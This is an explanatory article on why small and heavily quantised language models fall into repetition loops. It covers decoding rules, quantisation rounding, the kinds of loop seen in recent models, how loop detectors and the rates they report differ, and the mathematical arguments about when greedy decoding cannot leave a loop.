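# Repetition and Garbage Output in Small and Heavily Quantised Language Models, and Why Greedy Decoding Gets Stuck

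## How a language model picks words, and what failed output looks like

Chatbots, coding assistants and translation tools run on language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Most of their output is fluent, but some models repeat one phrase until they reach the length limit, or produce a string of meaningless words. Researchers call such output degenerate, meaning that the text has stopped carrying information. It is most common in small models and in models stored at very low numerical precision. Always choosing the most likely next word makes the problem worse.

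### The generation cycle

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The context consists of the instructions, the user's question and whatever the model has already written in reply. The network computes a list of numbers that summarises the context, then compares it with a stored list for every token in the vocabulary. This comparison gives each token a raw score, called its logit.

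*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example using a toy model with four possible next tokens, each standing for something a customer-service program could do: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The context is "refund order please", which the model summarises as the pair (1.0, 0.5). The stored pair for "look up" is (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three tokens have logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

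Logits can be negative and need not add up to one, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total. Here the four powers are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, the total is 19.125, and the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

Aboulalaâ stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) that the network's output at each step is the whole set of token probabilities, and that picking one token is a separate decision. Software called the decoder picks the token and appends it to the context, and the cycle starts again.

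The vocabulary also contains a special end token, and the text is complete when the decoder picks it. Like every other token, the end token has a logit that is converted to a probability. If the decoder always takes the most probable token and that is never the end token, the text never ends by itself. The surrounding software therefore cuts the output off at a maximum length.

No step in this cycle examines the whole text. The decoder works one token at a time and does not check for repeated paragraphs, as Sebastian Raschka points out in an online explainer on repetition loops. Each chosen token goes back into the context, so a phrase that has already appeared twice can become more likely to appear a third time. The probabilities estimate how often a continuation would appear in text like the training text, so a high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it.

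### Greedy decoding, temperature and top-p

The simplest decoding method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. In the toy example, it picks "look up" on every run. It gives the same text whenever the model, context and numerical conditions are the same, so people use it when they want repeatable results.

Greedy text is nevertheless unusual. Suppose the top token has probability 0.637 at each of ten steps. A decoder that sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities would follow the greedy path about once in 90 tries (0.637^10 ≈ 0.011). Any other single path is even less likely, so this doesn't make greedy decoding wrong. But ordinary text contains a steady share of less likely words, which greedy text lacks. Aboulalaâ compares it to a biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Heads is the best guess for every toss, but a long run with no tails almost never happens.

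Sampling decoders do draw at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading tokens. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before it applies softmax:

probability of a token = exp(its logit / T) ÷ the sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens

Hydari and Iqbal recompute their four probabilities at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny |
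|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. As the temperature T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one. Setting T to 0 would mean dividing by zero, so programs that offer this setting usually use greedy decoding instead, which matches the formula's behaviour near zero.

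Temperature never removes a token. Even at 0.5, "deny" keeps about one chance in a thousand, and a real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of improbable tokens. In Aboulalaâ's illustration, the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, so a text of 500 tokens is practically certain to contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling to cut off this tail of improbable tokens. The decoder sorts the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws the next token from that set.

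With p set to 0.9 and temperature 1, the toy decoder keeps the first three tokens, whose probabilities add up to 0.981, and drops "deny". The three probabilities are then rescaled to 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145. With p at 0.6, the decoder keeps only "look up" and must pick it. Top-p sampling is therefore the same as greedy decoding at any step where the most likely token's probability is at least p.

### Small models and rounded weights

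Researchers have not settled on what counts as a small model. *Small* usually refers to the number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) counts a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 covered most models below 10 billion parameters. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) finds upper bounds of roughly 5 to 10 billion in the literature, and *Less Is More* (2026), which is about building a small model into a mobile app, uses 3 billion. Ten billion is a workable ceiling, but the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 also loops.

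Small models are appealing because they can run on hardware their users already own. A model in a data centre needs a network connection, adds delay, costs money to serve and may receive data that its user would rather keep private. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) also lists offline access and control over which version of the model is running as advantages, but cautions that logging and telemetry can leak data even from a local machine.

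Memory is the usual obstacle to running a language model on a consumer device. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) estimates that the weights of Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, take up 32.8 GB at 32 bits per weight, 16.4 GB at 16 bits and 8.2 GB at 8 bits, excluding working memory. At the same rate, they would take up about 4 GB at 4 bits and 2 GB at 2 bits. Many entry-level and mid-range consumer devices have 8 GB of memory or less, so the number of bits per weight determines whether the model runs on them.

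Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantisation, and it works by rounding. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right on Q*, use this version of the rule:

code = clamp(round(w / s) + z, 0, 2^N − 1)

rebuilt weight = s × (code − z)

Here w is the original weight and N the number of bits. The scale s is the gap between neighbouring levels, and the zero point z is the code that stands for zero. The clamp moves any code outside the available range to the nearest end of that range. The computer stores only the codes, plus one scale and one zero point for each group of weights. Zheng and colleagues use groups of 128 weights.

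This example instead uses a group of four values: 0.31, −0.15, 0.05 and −0.40. They span 0.71. Four bits give 16 levels with 15 gaps between them, so the scale is 0.71 / 15, or 0.0473, and the zero point is 8. Two bits give 4 levels with 3 gaps, so the scale is 0.237 and the zero point is 2.

| Original weight | 4-bit code | Rebuilt from 4 bits | 2-bit code | Rebuilt from 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
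| 0.31 | 15 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.24 |
| −0.15 | 5 | −0.14 | 1 | −0.24 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 0.05 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.40 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.47 |

At 4 bits, no weight changes by more than about 0.02, but at 2 bits the third weight becomes zero and the second grows by more than half. The clamp changes nothing in this group because the scale covers the whole range. If the same 4-bit scale were applied to a weight of 0.60, the rule would produce code 21, the clamp would reduce it to 15, and the restored weight would be 0.33.

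Errors like these enter the calculation of every logit. They may change nothing when one token leads by a wide margin, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a small shift swaps their order, and greedy decoding then produces a different sequence from that step on.

### What the failures look like

In a tight loop, the model repeats the exact same sequence of tokens until it hits the length limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, recorded one from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers). The model was using greedy decoding on a contest problem about grouping twelve letters into alphabetised pairs. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then restated several times, in varying words, that each pair is in alphabetical order. Finally, it got stuck repeating sentences such as "the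 word is the same as the pair sorted".

In a soft loop, the output keeps its outward form while its content collapses. The clearest case comes from Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues' *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a study that edits the weights of Gemma 4 models to suppress loops. The researchers asked Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of the four models they tested, for all 88 constellations in alphabetical order. The first 47 entries were mostly right and ended with Virgo. All 41 entries from 48 to 88 were Volans, with the numbering still correct. Volans comes 87th in a true alphabetical list, so the model had skipped dozens of names and reached the end of the alphabet with 40 numbered places still to fill. Seven of eight runs on this prompt collapsed in a similar way. The runs used sampling, with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, rather than greedy decoding.

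In a doom loop, a reasoning model keeps returning to one point without settling it. These loops are harder to identify because the wording keeps changing. When the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 tried to list the episodes of the television series *The Wire*, it could spend thousands of tokens on a single title. It would propose "The Detail", reject it, write "I am looping", announce a fresh start and return to the same title. Some of these runs eventually became tight loops, while others kept rephrasing until the limit. The term "doom loop" is not used consistently. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026), from the model developer Liquid AI, applies it to any span that repeats without end, which would include the tight loops above.

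Very low precision causes a different kind of failure. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, gave quantised copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B simple facts to complete, such as the capital of a country. In the 4-bit copy, the correct answer ranked lower than before but usually stayed among the top few candidates. In the 2-bit copy, it fell to a rank in the thousands, and the output was reduced to very common tokens such as "the" and the full stop. This output had no content from the start, unlike in the letter-pair problem, where a phrase gets stuck.

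The remaining kind of failed output is failure to stop. Pipis and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning would often solve a problem, present the answer, and then repeat lines like "We'll produce answer in plain text" indefinitely. Most of the models they tested looped more on hard problems, but Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy ones, apparently because it reached the answer more often on those and the looping began after the answer. A faulty set-up can also cause failure to stop. Raschka notes that if the software has the wrong marker for the end of a turn, a chat model may carry on writing both sides of the conversation.

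Running to the limit and repeating are separate faults, though they often occur together. After Lazaridis and colleagues retrained another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, 181 outputs that had contained loops no longer did, but 113 of those still ran to the limit.

### Why loop rates from different studies don't compare

Thousands of outputs are too many to read by hand, so researchers write a detector, a short program that marks an output as looping if it meets a set rule. The loop rate is the share of outputs the detector marks. Three of the detectors in recent use differ considerably.

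| Detector | Marks an output as looping when | Output needed to catch a repeated 30-token sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | some 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times | 600 tokens |
| Lazaridis and colleagues | a block of 5 to 40 tokens repeats at least three times at the very end, or four lines in a row match once list numbers are gone | 90 tokens |
| Liquid AI | a section repeats at least four times, over at least 60 characters | about 120 tokens |

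Whether a detector catches the Volans list depends on its rule. The number at the start of each line changes, so no long sequence of tokens recurs exactly. A rule that looks only for exact copies therefore misses the list, but the line-matching rule catches it. A repeated paragraph of 200 tokens is too long for the 40-token bound that Lazaridis and colleagues set, but the other two detectors would catch it if the repetition went on long enough. All three can miss a doom loop that keeps rephrasing itself.

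Lazaridis and colleagues ran Liquid AI's detector and their own on the same outputs. On Qwen3.5-4B's answers to 400 prompts, Liquid AI's rule marked 181 as looping (45%) and theirs marked 74 (19%). They also tested both rules on 81 outputs, mostly from list-writing prompts, in which human reviewers who could not see the detectors' results found 44 cases of repetition. This time Liquid AI's rule marked fewer outputs, 27 against 41. Of those, 26 of Liquid AI's and 36 of the researchers' were correct. Most of the cases Liquid AI's rule missed were collapsed lists like the constellations. Rates from one detector therefore can't be converted into rates from the other, because the gap depends on which kind of loop the prompts provoke. The human judgments are also uncertain, since the reviewers initially disagreed on 12 of the 81 outputs.

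Thresholds matter as much as the form of the rule. QwQ-32B, the larger "teacher" model whose outputs were used to train OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 4% of its greedy answers under the 30-token, 20-times rule. When Pipis and colleagues loosened the rule to a 10-token sequence appearing 10 times, the figure rose to 49%. They read outputs that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as algebra that the model had good reason to repeat. The looser rule also distorted the comparison between models. The student looped seven or eight times as often as its teacher under the strict rule (30% against 4%), but less than twice as often under the loose one (84% against 49%). Smaller changes to the strict rule did not affect the ranking of the models.

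Detectors can also flag good output as failed. In some runs the largest Gemma 4 model ended its constellation list by writing "(none)" after each of the letters W, X, Y and Z. The detector marked the output as a loop because it contained four matching lines in a row, although the list was complete and the model stopped normally.

The studies also set different length limits. Pipis and colleagues let their reasoning models write up to about 30,000 tokens, while Lazaridis and colleagues cut most of theirs off at 1,536, too early to see any loop that begins late in a long piece of reasoning. The prompts also differed, with contest mathematics in the first study and factual lists in the second. Liquid AI reports a loop rate of 10.2% for an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B, and Pipis and colleagues report 10% for OpenThinker3-7B at temperature 0. The similarity is no reason to think that the two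 models loop equally often, because the rates come from different rules applied to different tasks.

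## Measurements of repetition in greedy output

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, the 2019 paper that introduced top-p sampling, also measured how often a model gets stuck repeating itself. The researchers gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web pages and had it continue each one for up to 200 tokens. They counted an output as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

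| Source of the text | Repetitive outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Perplexity, in the last column, measures how improbable a text is according to the model:

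perplexity = exp(−average of ln(probability) over the tokens of the text)

If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. The human text's perplexity of 12.38 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 8%, and the greedy output's perplexity of 1.50 corresponds to about 67%.

Beam search, a relative of greedy decoding, keeps several unfinished texts at once, extends each by every possible token, and retains those with the highest total probability. It looks far less repetitive than greedy decoding here, but the researchers found that keeping more candidates reduces repetition largely because the outputs get shorter.

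Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, fixed the length instead. They trained a model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, then gave it 50 words of an article and had it write the next 100. Their measure was the share of repeated n-grams, which are runs of n words, with n set to four:

repetition = 1 − (different four-word runs ÷ all four-word runs)

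"The cat sat down" written three times in a row contains nine four-word runs, five of which repeat an earlier one, so it scores 56%. Greedy continuations averaged 43%, against 0.5% for human text. On a second set of articles, greedy decoding scored 44% and beam search 52%, so beam search loses its advantage when it can't stop early. These percentages measure how much of the text repeats, so the 43% doesn't conflict with the 74% for GPT-2, which is the share of outputs that get stuck.

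Some of the loops were crude, as when the model followed a list of languages by repeating "Portuguese" until it reached its length limit. In a basketball player's biography, it kept writing that he "was named" to a team, changing little except the date. That passage scored only 0.28 even though it added almost no new information, much like the soft loops of current models.

Welleck and colleagues also tested the model's predictions on real articles, where it predicted each word from the original text instead of its own output. Its top guess had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word. The model therefore leans towards repetition even before its own output can reinforce the tendency.

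### How repetition raises its own probability

The GPT-2 researchers had noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, and that this holds for nearly any phrase, including random ones. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this self-reinforcement in a model with 750 million parameters and the same design and training text as the Wikipedia model above. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of randomly chosen words. They fed each one to the model repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

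They repeated the sentences by hand because a model generating freely doesn't always loop, and when it does, the copies differ slightly, which makes them hard to align. They also wanted to know whether the effect was specific to sentences the model would write itself.

Three metrics summarise the results. Suppose a four-token sentence has these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
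|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Second copy | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Top choice in the second copy? | yes | no | no | yes |

The average token probability rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The rate of increased probability is 3 out of 4, because token 3 became less likely. The winner rate is 2 out of 4. It counts tokens whose probability has risen since the first copy and that have become the model's top choice. The winner rate matters most for greedy decoding, which copies a token only when it is the top choice.

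With one earlier copy in the context, over 90% of tokens in all three sets, including the random strings, were more probable than they had been the first time. As copies accumulated, all three metrics rose almost without interruption and then levelled off. They levelled off within a few repetitions for real sentences and rose more slowly for random strings. Since they rose even for random strings, the effect can't depend on the sentence making sense. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut: when the last few words match an earlier passage, it copies whatever came next.

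The same thing happens in loops that the model produces by itself. Under greedy decoding, it once kept repeating "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", and the probability of "located" rose with almost every repetition.

To see which sentences were most at risk, the team sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by their average token probability in the first copy. The groups that started higher also ended higher, in both token probability and winner rate. The final level is what matters for greedy decoding, but this result doesn't show that likely sentences rose more, because they also started higher.

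Newer models behave similarly. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, repeated the measurement on eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using English and Chinese sentences and up to 200 copies. They plotted log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which separates probabilities that all look like 1 on an ordinary scale. The curves rose steeply over the first few copies, and most then kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the log-odds of a typical token ranged from 6 for Llama-3.2-3B, which means about a 1 in 400 chance of leaving the loop at that token, to 18 for Gemma-2-9B, which means about 1 in 66 million. The ceiling in the earlier curves may therefore be partly an effect of the scale. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models with some of their weights removed, shows the same rapid rise for one repeated sentence.

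### Why greedy text is the most exposed

Greedy decoding writes likely sentences, and these reach the highest probabilities when repeated, so it fills the context with the text most prone to repetition. Because it always picks the most probable token, it copies a whole sentence once each token of that sentence is the top choice. The extra copy usually makes another repetition more likely.

Sampling weakens both parts of this process. It produces less likely sentences, and it sometimes picks a token that breaks the match with the earlier copy. When Xu and colleagues ran their ordinary model with greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word runs in its continuations were repeats. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, only 1.4% were repeats, close to the 1.1% they measured in human text. The weights were the same in both tests, so the decoding rule accounts for the whole difference.

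*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* conjectures that human text keeps mixing in less likely words because people try not to state the obvious. The paper therefore concluded that larger models trained on the same next-word objective were unlikely to solve the problem. This conclusion has partly held up. In 2025, Pipis and colleagues found that every reasoning model they tested on contest mathematics looped at temperature 0, though the larger models in each family looped less.

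### How often current models loop

Loops still occur with the sampling settings that developers recommend, which most people use. Chen and Wang tested Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.6, with top-p at 0.95 and 0.9 respectively and a limit of 3,000 tokens. They counted a loop when a span of at least four tokens appeared five or more times in a row and covered at least 60 tokens.

| Type of prompt | Outputs per model | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
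|---|---|---|---|
| Prose writing | 180 | 0% | 7.2% |
| Structured output | 360 | 20.8% | 16.1% |

The structured prompts asked for output such as tables, lists, logs, dialogue and JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. Correct output of this kind reuses labels and line openings, so each new entry starts in a context that closely matches the previous one. That probably explains part of the gap, although the experiment didn't isolate this effect. Most of these loops ran to the limit, including 59 of Qwen's 75 and 54 of Llama's 58.

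Three other models received the same structured prompts, and their loop rates were 1% for Gemma-2-9B, 25% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Phi-4-mini. Loop rates can't be read off the reinforcement curves, because a model that rarely enters a loop can still be very hard to get out of one. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest loop rate of these three models but the highest log-odds of all eleven models after 200 copies.

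These numbers depend on the choice of detector, though less than in the comparisons between studies. Across 1,780 outputs from four test runs, the detector found loops in 13%. A looser version, requiring three repeats and 30 tokens, found them in 17%, and a stricter one, requiring ten repeats and 150 tokens, found them in 9%.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) studied what models write from minimal prompts. They used 36 openers such as "Actually," and removed the chat template, the markup that normally indicates that the model is answering a user. Sixteen open models, from 3 to 671 billion parameters, produced 256,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Kwon and Zou called a text degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters appeared five or more times in a row and the repeats made up at least 5% of the text.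 By this definition, 6.8% of the texts were degenerate, and in over 96% of those the repetition continued to the token limit.

The model families differed in how often they looped and what they repeated. DeepSeek models produced degenerate text in 1.9% of cases and Qwen models in 10.3%. DeepSeek's loops began earliest, after about 3,000 characters on average, while loops in Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models began after more than 6,000. Qwen's repeated phrases averaged 250 characters, and over a quarter of its degenerate texts contained stock polite phrases such as "let me know". GPT-OSS's repeated segments averaged 42 characters, mostly because it repeated formatting marks such as empty code blocks.

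These rates don't apply to ordinary chat. With the chat template, the models often responded to the same openers with a short question about what the user wanted, which was too short to leave much room for repetition. The families also contained models of different sizes and types, so the gap between DeepSeek and Qwen can't be attributed to any one feature of how their developers built them.

The figures are lower on more ordinary tasks. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts, including mathematics, code and medical questions, from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Only a few percent of the answers fell into repetition that lasted until the 4,096-token limit.

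Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, found even fewer tight loops on 100 school mathematics problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model produced one severe loop when stored at 4 bits and none at 16 bits. But 22 outputs at 4 bits and 28 at 16 bits reached the 2,048-token limit, so counting cut-off outputs as loops would badly overstate looping on this task.

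### Looping text looks highly probable

A model's probabilities rise when its output gets stuck in a loop. In the GPT-2 table, the greedy text has a perplexity of 1.50, compared with 12.38 for human text, so a program that ranked texts by the model's own probability would rank the loops above the human text.

Ettifouri and colleagues show why one tempting alarm fails. At each step it computes

step = ln(probability of the chosen token) + entropy

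Entropy is the average of −ln(probability) over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and it is high when the model has many plausible options. If the decoder samples from those probabilities, the steps average zero. The alarm goes off when their running total drifts too far. In the refund example, the entropy is 0.96. Choosing "look up" (probability 0.637) gives a step of +0.51, and choosing "deny" (0.019) gives −3.00. In a loop where the next token has a probability of 0.999, the logarithm and the entropy are both close to zero. Each step is then about 0.007, so the total barely moves and the alarm doesn't go off.

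On artificial token streams designed to imitate different kinds of output, this alarm went off in 63% of the healthy streams and only 42% of the looping ones. The researchers replaced it with one that also measures how much of the recent text recurs word for word.

An alarm could instead trigger on suspiciously high probabilities, but it would also flag plenty of acceptable text that is highly predictable. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) collected runs of six tokens in which Pythia-6.9B gave every token a probability of at least 0.9. About a fifth of the runs repeated part of the prompt, and 41% matched the training data exactly, including standard text such as legal disclaimers and web-page code. On genetics prompts, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the number of such runs from 1,337 to 8,787 and made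 the output more repetitive. Part of the increase in runs arises because the study computed probabilities after applying the temperature, and a lower temperature raises the probability of the most likely tokens.

High confidence is also a poor predictor of an upcoming loop. De Negri and colleagues tested alarms based on confidence and on repeated words, setting each threshold so that about 5% of healthy answers would trigger the alarm. None gave a warning before the loop started much more often than randomly placed alarms did. Recognising a loop afterwards was easier. On their data, checking whether an answer had reached the length limit separated looping from healthy answers almost perfectly.

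### Why a loop begins

The reinforcement curves start from a sentence that the researchers put in the context, so they show how a loop grows but not why the model starts repeating. A rise in a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as an increase, but a greedy decoder would still pick a different token. Over 90% of tokens can therefore become more likely after one copy without the model ever producing a second copy by itself. Chen and Wang state that they study how a model leaves a loop, not how it enters one.

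Imitation of the training text doesn't obviously explain the repetition either. Xu and colleagues trained their model on Wikitext-103, where only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before, so it had seen almost no examples of repetition. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't reach the deeper causes, which might lie in the network's architecture, in how it represents words, or in language itself. Welleck and colleagues also called the cause unknown, though they argued that the standard training objective was a primary factor. All of these causes would produce the same repetitive output, so counting more repetitions won't distinguish them. Experiments would need to change the training data, the objective or the network and check whether the loops change too.

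## The mathematics of a loop that greedy decoding cannot leave

Greedy decoding must eventually repeat itself if the model reads only the last W tokens and the decoder never picks the end token. Under these conditions, each window of W tokens determines the next window. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many windows, so one must eventually recur, and the output then repeats the same cycle forever.

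Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three tokens. Its most probable next token is 1 when the window contains an even number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Starting from 000, greedy decoding changes the window to 001, 010, 100 and then 000 again, so the output repeats 1000 forever.

Pakniyat (2026) proves this for any language model with a fixed window, in a paper that treats text generation as a control theory problem. The proof assumes that the same window always produces the same token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that online services often break this assumption, because they process many users' requests together and the rounding can vary with the batch. This variation could move a greedy decoder out of a cycle at a step where the top tokens are nearly tied, but not where one token leads by a wide margin.

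### Why the proof explains little

The smallest GPT-2 model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which allows about 10^4,814 full windows. The theorem guarantees a repeat only within roughly that many steps. For GPT-3, *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) counts about 10^9,632 possible one-token moves between contexts. A decoder could write varied text for longer than the age of the universe without violating the theorem, but real loops set in after tens, hundreds or thousands of tokens.

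The proof also depends on old text dropping out of the context window, and most observed loops happen before any does. Chen and Wang stopped their test outputs at 3,000 new tokens, and even Gemma-2-9B has a window of 8,192. Until the window fills, the context gets longer with every token. Fifty copies of a sentence are a different context from forty-nine, and the proof doesn't show that a fifty-first must follow. Having finitely many states therefore can't explain a loop in which no state has recurred, although Pakniyat calls looping a direct consequence of it. It also can't explain differences between models, since it applies equally to all of them.

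Contexts recur quickly when the model sees very little text. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model rephrased a sentence, then received only that rephrasing as its next input, for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, the output usually settled within a few rounds on one sentence or a short cycle of near-paraphrases. With sampling, the model took longer to repeat an earlier sentence.

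The argument fails if the system never discards text. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) considers a window that moves along a long text while the model appends new tokens to the end. The text that the window has not yet reached acts as memory that can keep growing, so the system can have infinitely many states even at temperature 0.

### When the context keeps growing

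Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, try to prove that loops arise even when no text is discarded. They study networks that round their numbers to a fixed precision. Because of the rounding, the earlier output can affect the next token only through the answers to a finite list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain token has appeared. An answer can change from no to yes as the text grows, but never back, so the answers eventually stop changing. From then on the next token depends only on the last one, and an endless output settles into a cycle in which no token appears twice.

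Their proof covers networks with separate parts for reading the input and writing the output, and they say a similar argument works for ordinary language models. But it leaves out positional encodings, which language models generally use to mark each token's place in the text. Real loops also don't fit its conclusion. The repeated sentence "the word is the same as the pair sorted" contains "the" three times, followed by a different word each time. If the next token depended only on the last one, greedy decoding would always follow "the" with the same word.

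Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model of a very long context, the network's output depends more and more on the last token and on overall statistics of the text, and a loop is a short cycle that the output tends towards. They assume that these statistics stay constant and that distant parts of the text are nearly independent. In an exact loop, one copy determines all the others, so the independence assumption fails where the loop begins. The theory might still describe text drifting towards a loop. *From Self-Attention to Markov Models* (2024) gives a small example of this drift, in which a randomly initialised network with a single attention layer generated 500 tokens and its output narrowed to one repeated token.

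*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves that the model's predictions are nearly identical for two contexts of the same length that end in the same token, if the contexts differ in a small enough share of positions. The proof covers the common kinds of positional encoding.

A 100-token prompt followed by a loop differs from a context made entirely of that loop in at most 100 positions. That is half of a 200-token text but only 1% of a 10,000-token one. So if the loop's next token has a clear lead over all others when the context is pure repetition, the model will eventually continue the loop after any prompt.

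The theorem gives no threshold for how small the share must be, so Pasten and colleagues tested several models on a string of 190 zeros. Changing one randomly chosen zero to a 1 never altered the predicted next token, and changing nine altered it in only two models. Changes near the start, where a prompt would be, had almost no effect. In another test, Llama-2-7B had to continue a repeating block of zeros ending in a single 1. When the block was too long, the model wrote the first 1 correctly and then only zeros.

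### The chance that a loop survives

The argument so far assumes that the model already favours the repetition, but doesn't quantify by how much. Chen and Wang give a way to calculate what happens next. They define a loop unit as the sequence of L tokens that repeats. At each position, q is the model's probability for the token that continues the loop, and the strongest rival is the most probable other token.

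While the loop continues, its context is known in advance: the prompt, some number of complete copies, and the beginning of the next copy. Each q is therefore a fixed number. The researchers can compute them all by running the repeated text through the network once, without waiting for the model to loop.

The decoder turns q into the probability that it will actually pick the loop token, after applying temperature, top-p or any other rule. Multiplying these probabilities over the L tokens of a copy gives Q, the chance of completing that copy. Starting with k copies in the context,

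chance of at least m more copies = Q(k) × Q(k+1) × … × Q(k+m−1)

This follows from the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, and it holds for any decoder. Chen and Wang checked it on real sampling runs, where they calculated a survival probability of 0.786 and observed 0.789.

A position is locked when the decoder picks the loop token with probability exactly one. If every position in every future copy is locked, the loop never ends.

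Pure sampling, which may rescale the probabilities by temperature but never removes a token, can't lock a position because every token keeps some probability. The loop can still last forever, though. If the chance of leaving were 10% in the first copy and halved with each further copy, the loop would have an 81% chance of never ending. The loop eventually ends if the chance of leaving each copy stays above some fixed minimum greater than zero, however small.

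### When the exit closes

Greedy decoding, top-p and min-p all remove tokens before choosing one. Min-p keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. When the loop token is the only one left, the decoder has to choose it and the loop continues.

| Decoding rule | A position is locked when |
|---|---|
| Pure sampling | never |
| Greedy decoding | q is larger than the strongest rival's probability |
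| Top-p, with p above one half | q is at least p |
| Min-p | the strongest rival falls below the set fraction of q |

Top-p sampling keeps only the loop token if its probability q is at least p, and keeps at least one other token if q is lower. This condition requires p to be above one half, because otherwise the loop token might not be the most probable. With p at 0.4, q at 0.45 and a rival token at 0.50, the decoder would keep only the rival.

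Min-p can remove every token except the loop token in cases where top-p keeps an alternative. Suppose the loop token's probability q is 0.85, the strongest rival has 0.05, and the other 0.10 is spread thinly over many tokens. Top-p at 0.9 keeps both the loop token and the rival, because together they reach 0.90. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 removes every token below 0.085, which leaves only the loop token.

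The difference between the rules is clear in a ten-token loop that has to repeat ten more times, which takes 100 steps. For simplicity, this example assumes that the probabilities are the same at every step.

| Probability of the loop token | Pure sampling, temperature 1 | Top-p 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.40, with the strongest rival at 0.35 | about 10^−40 | below 10^−35 | 1 |

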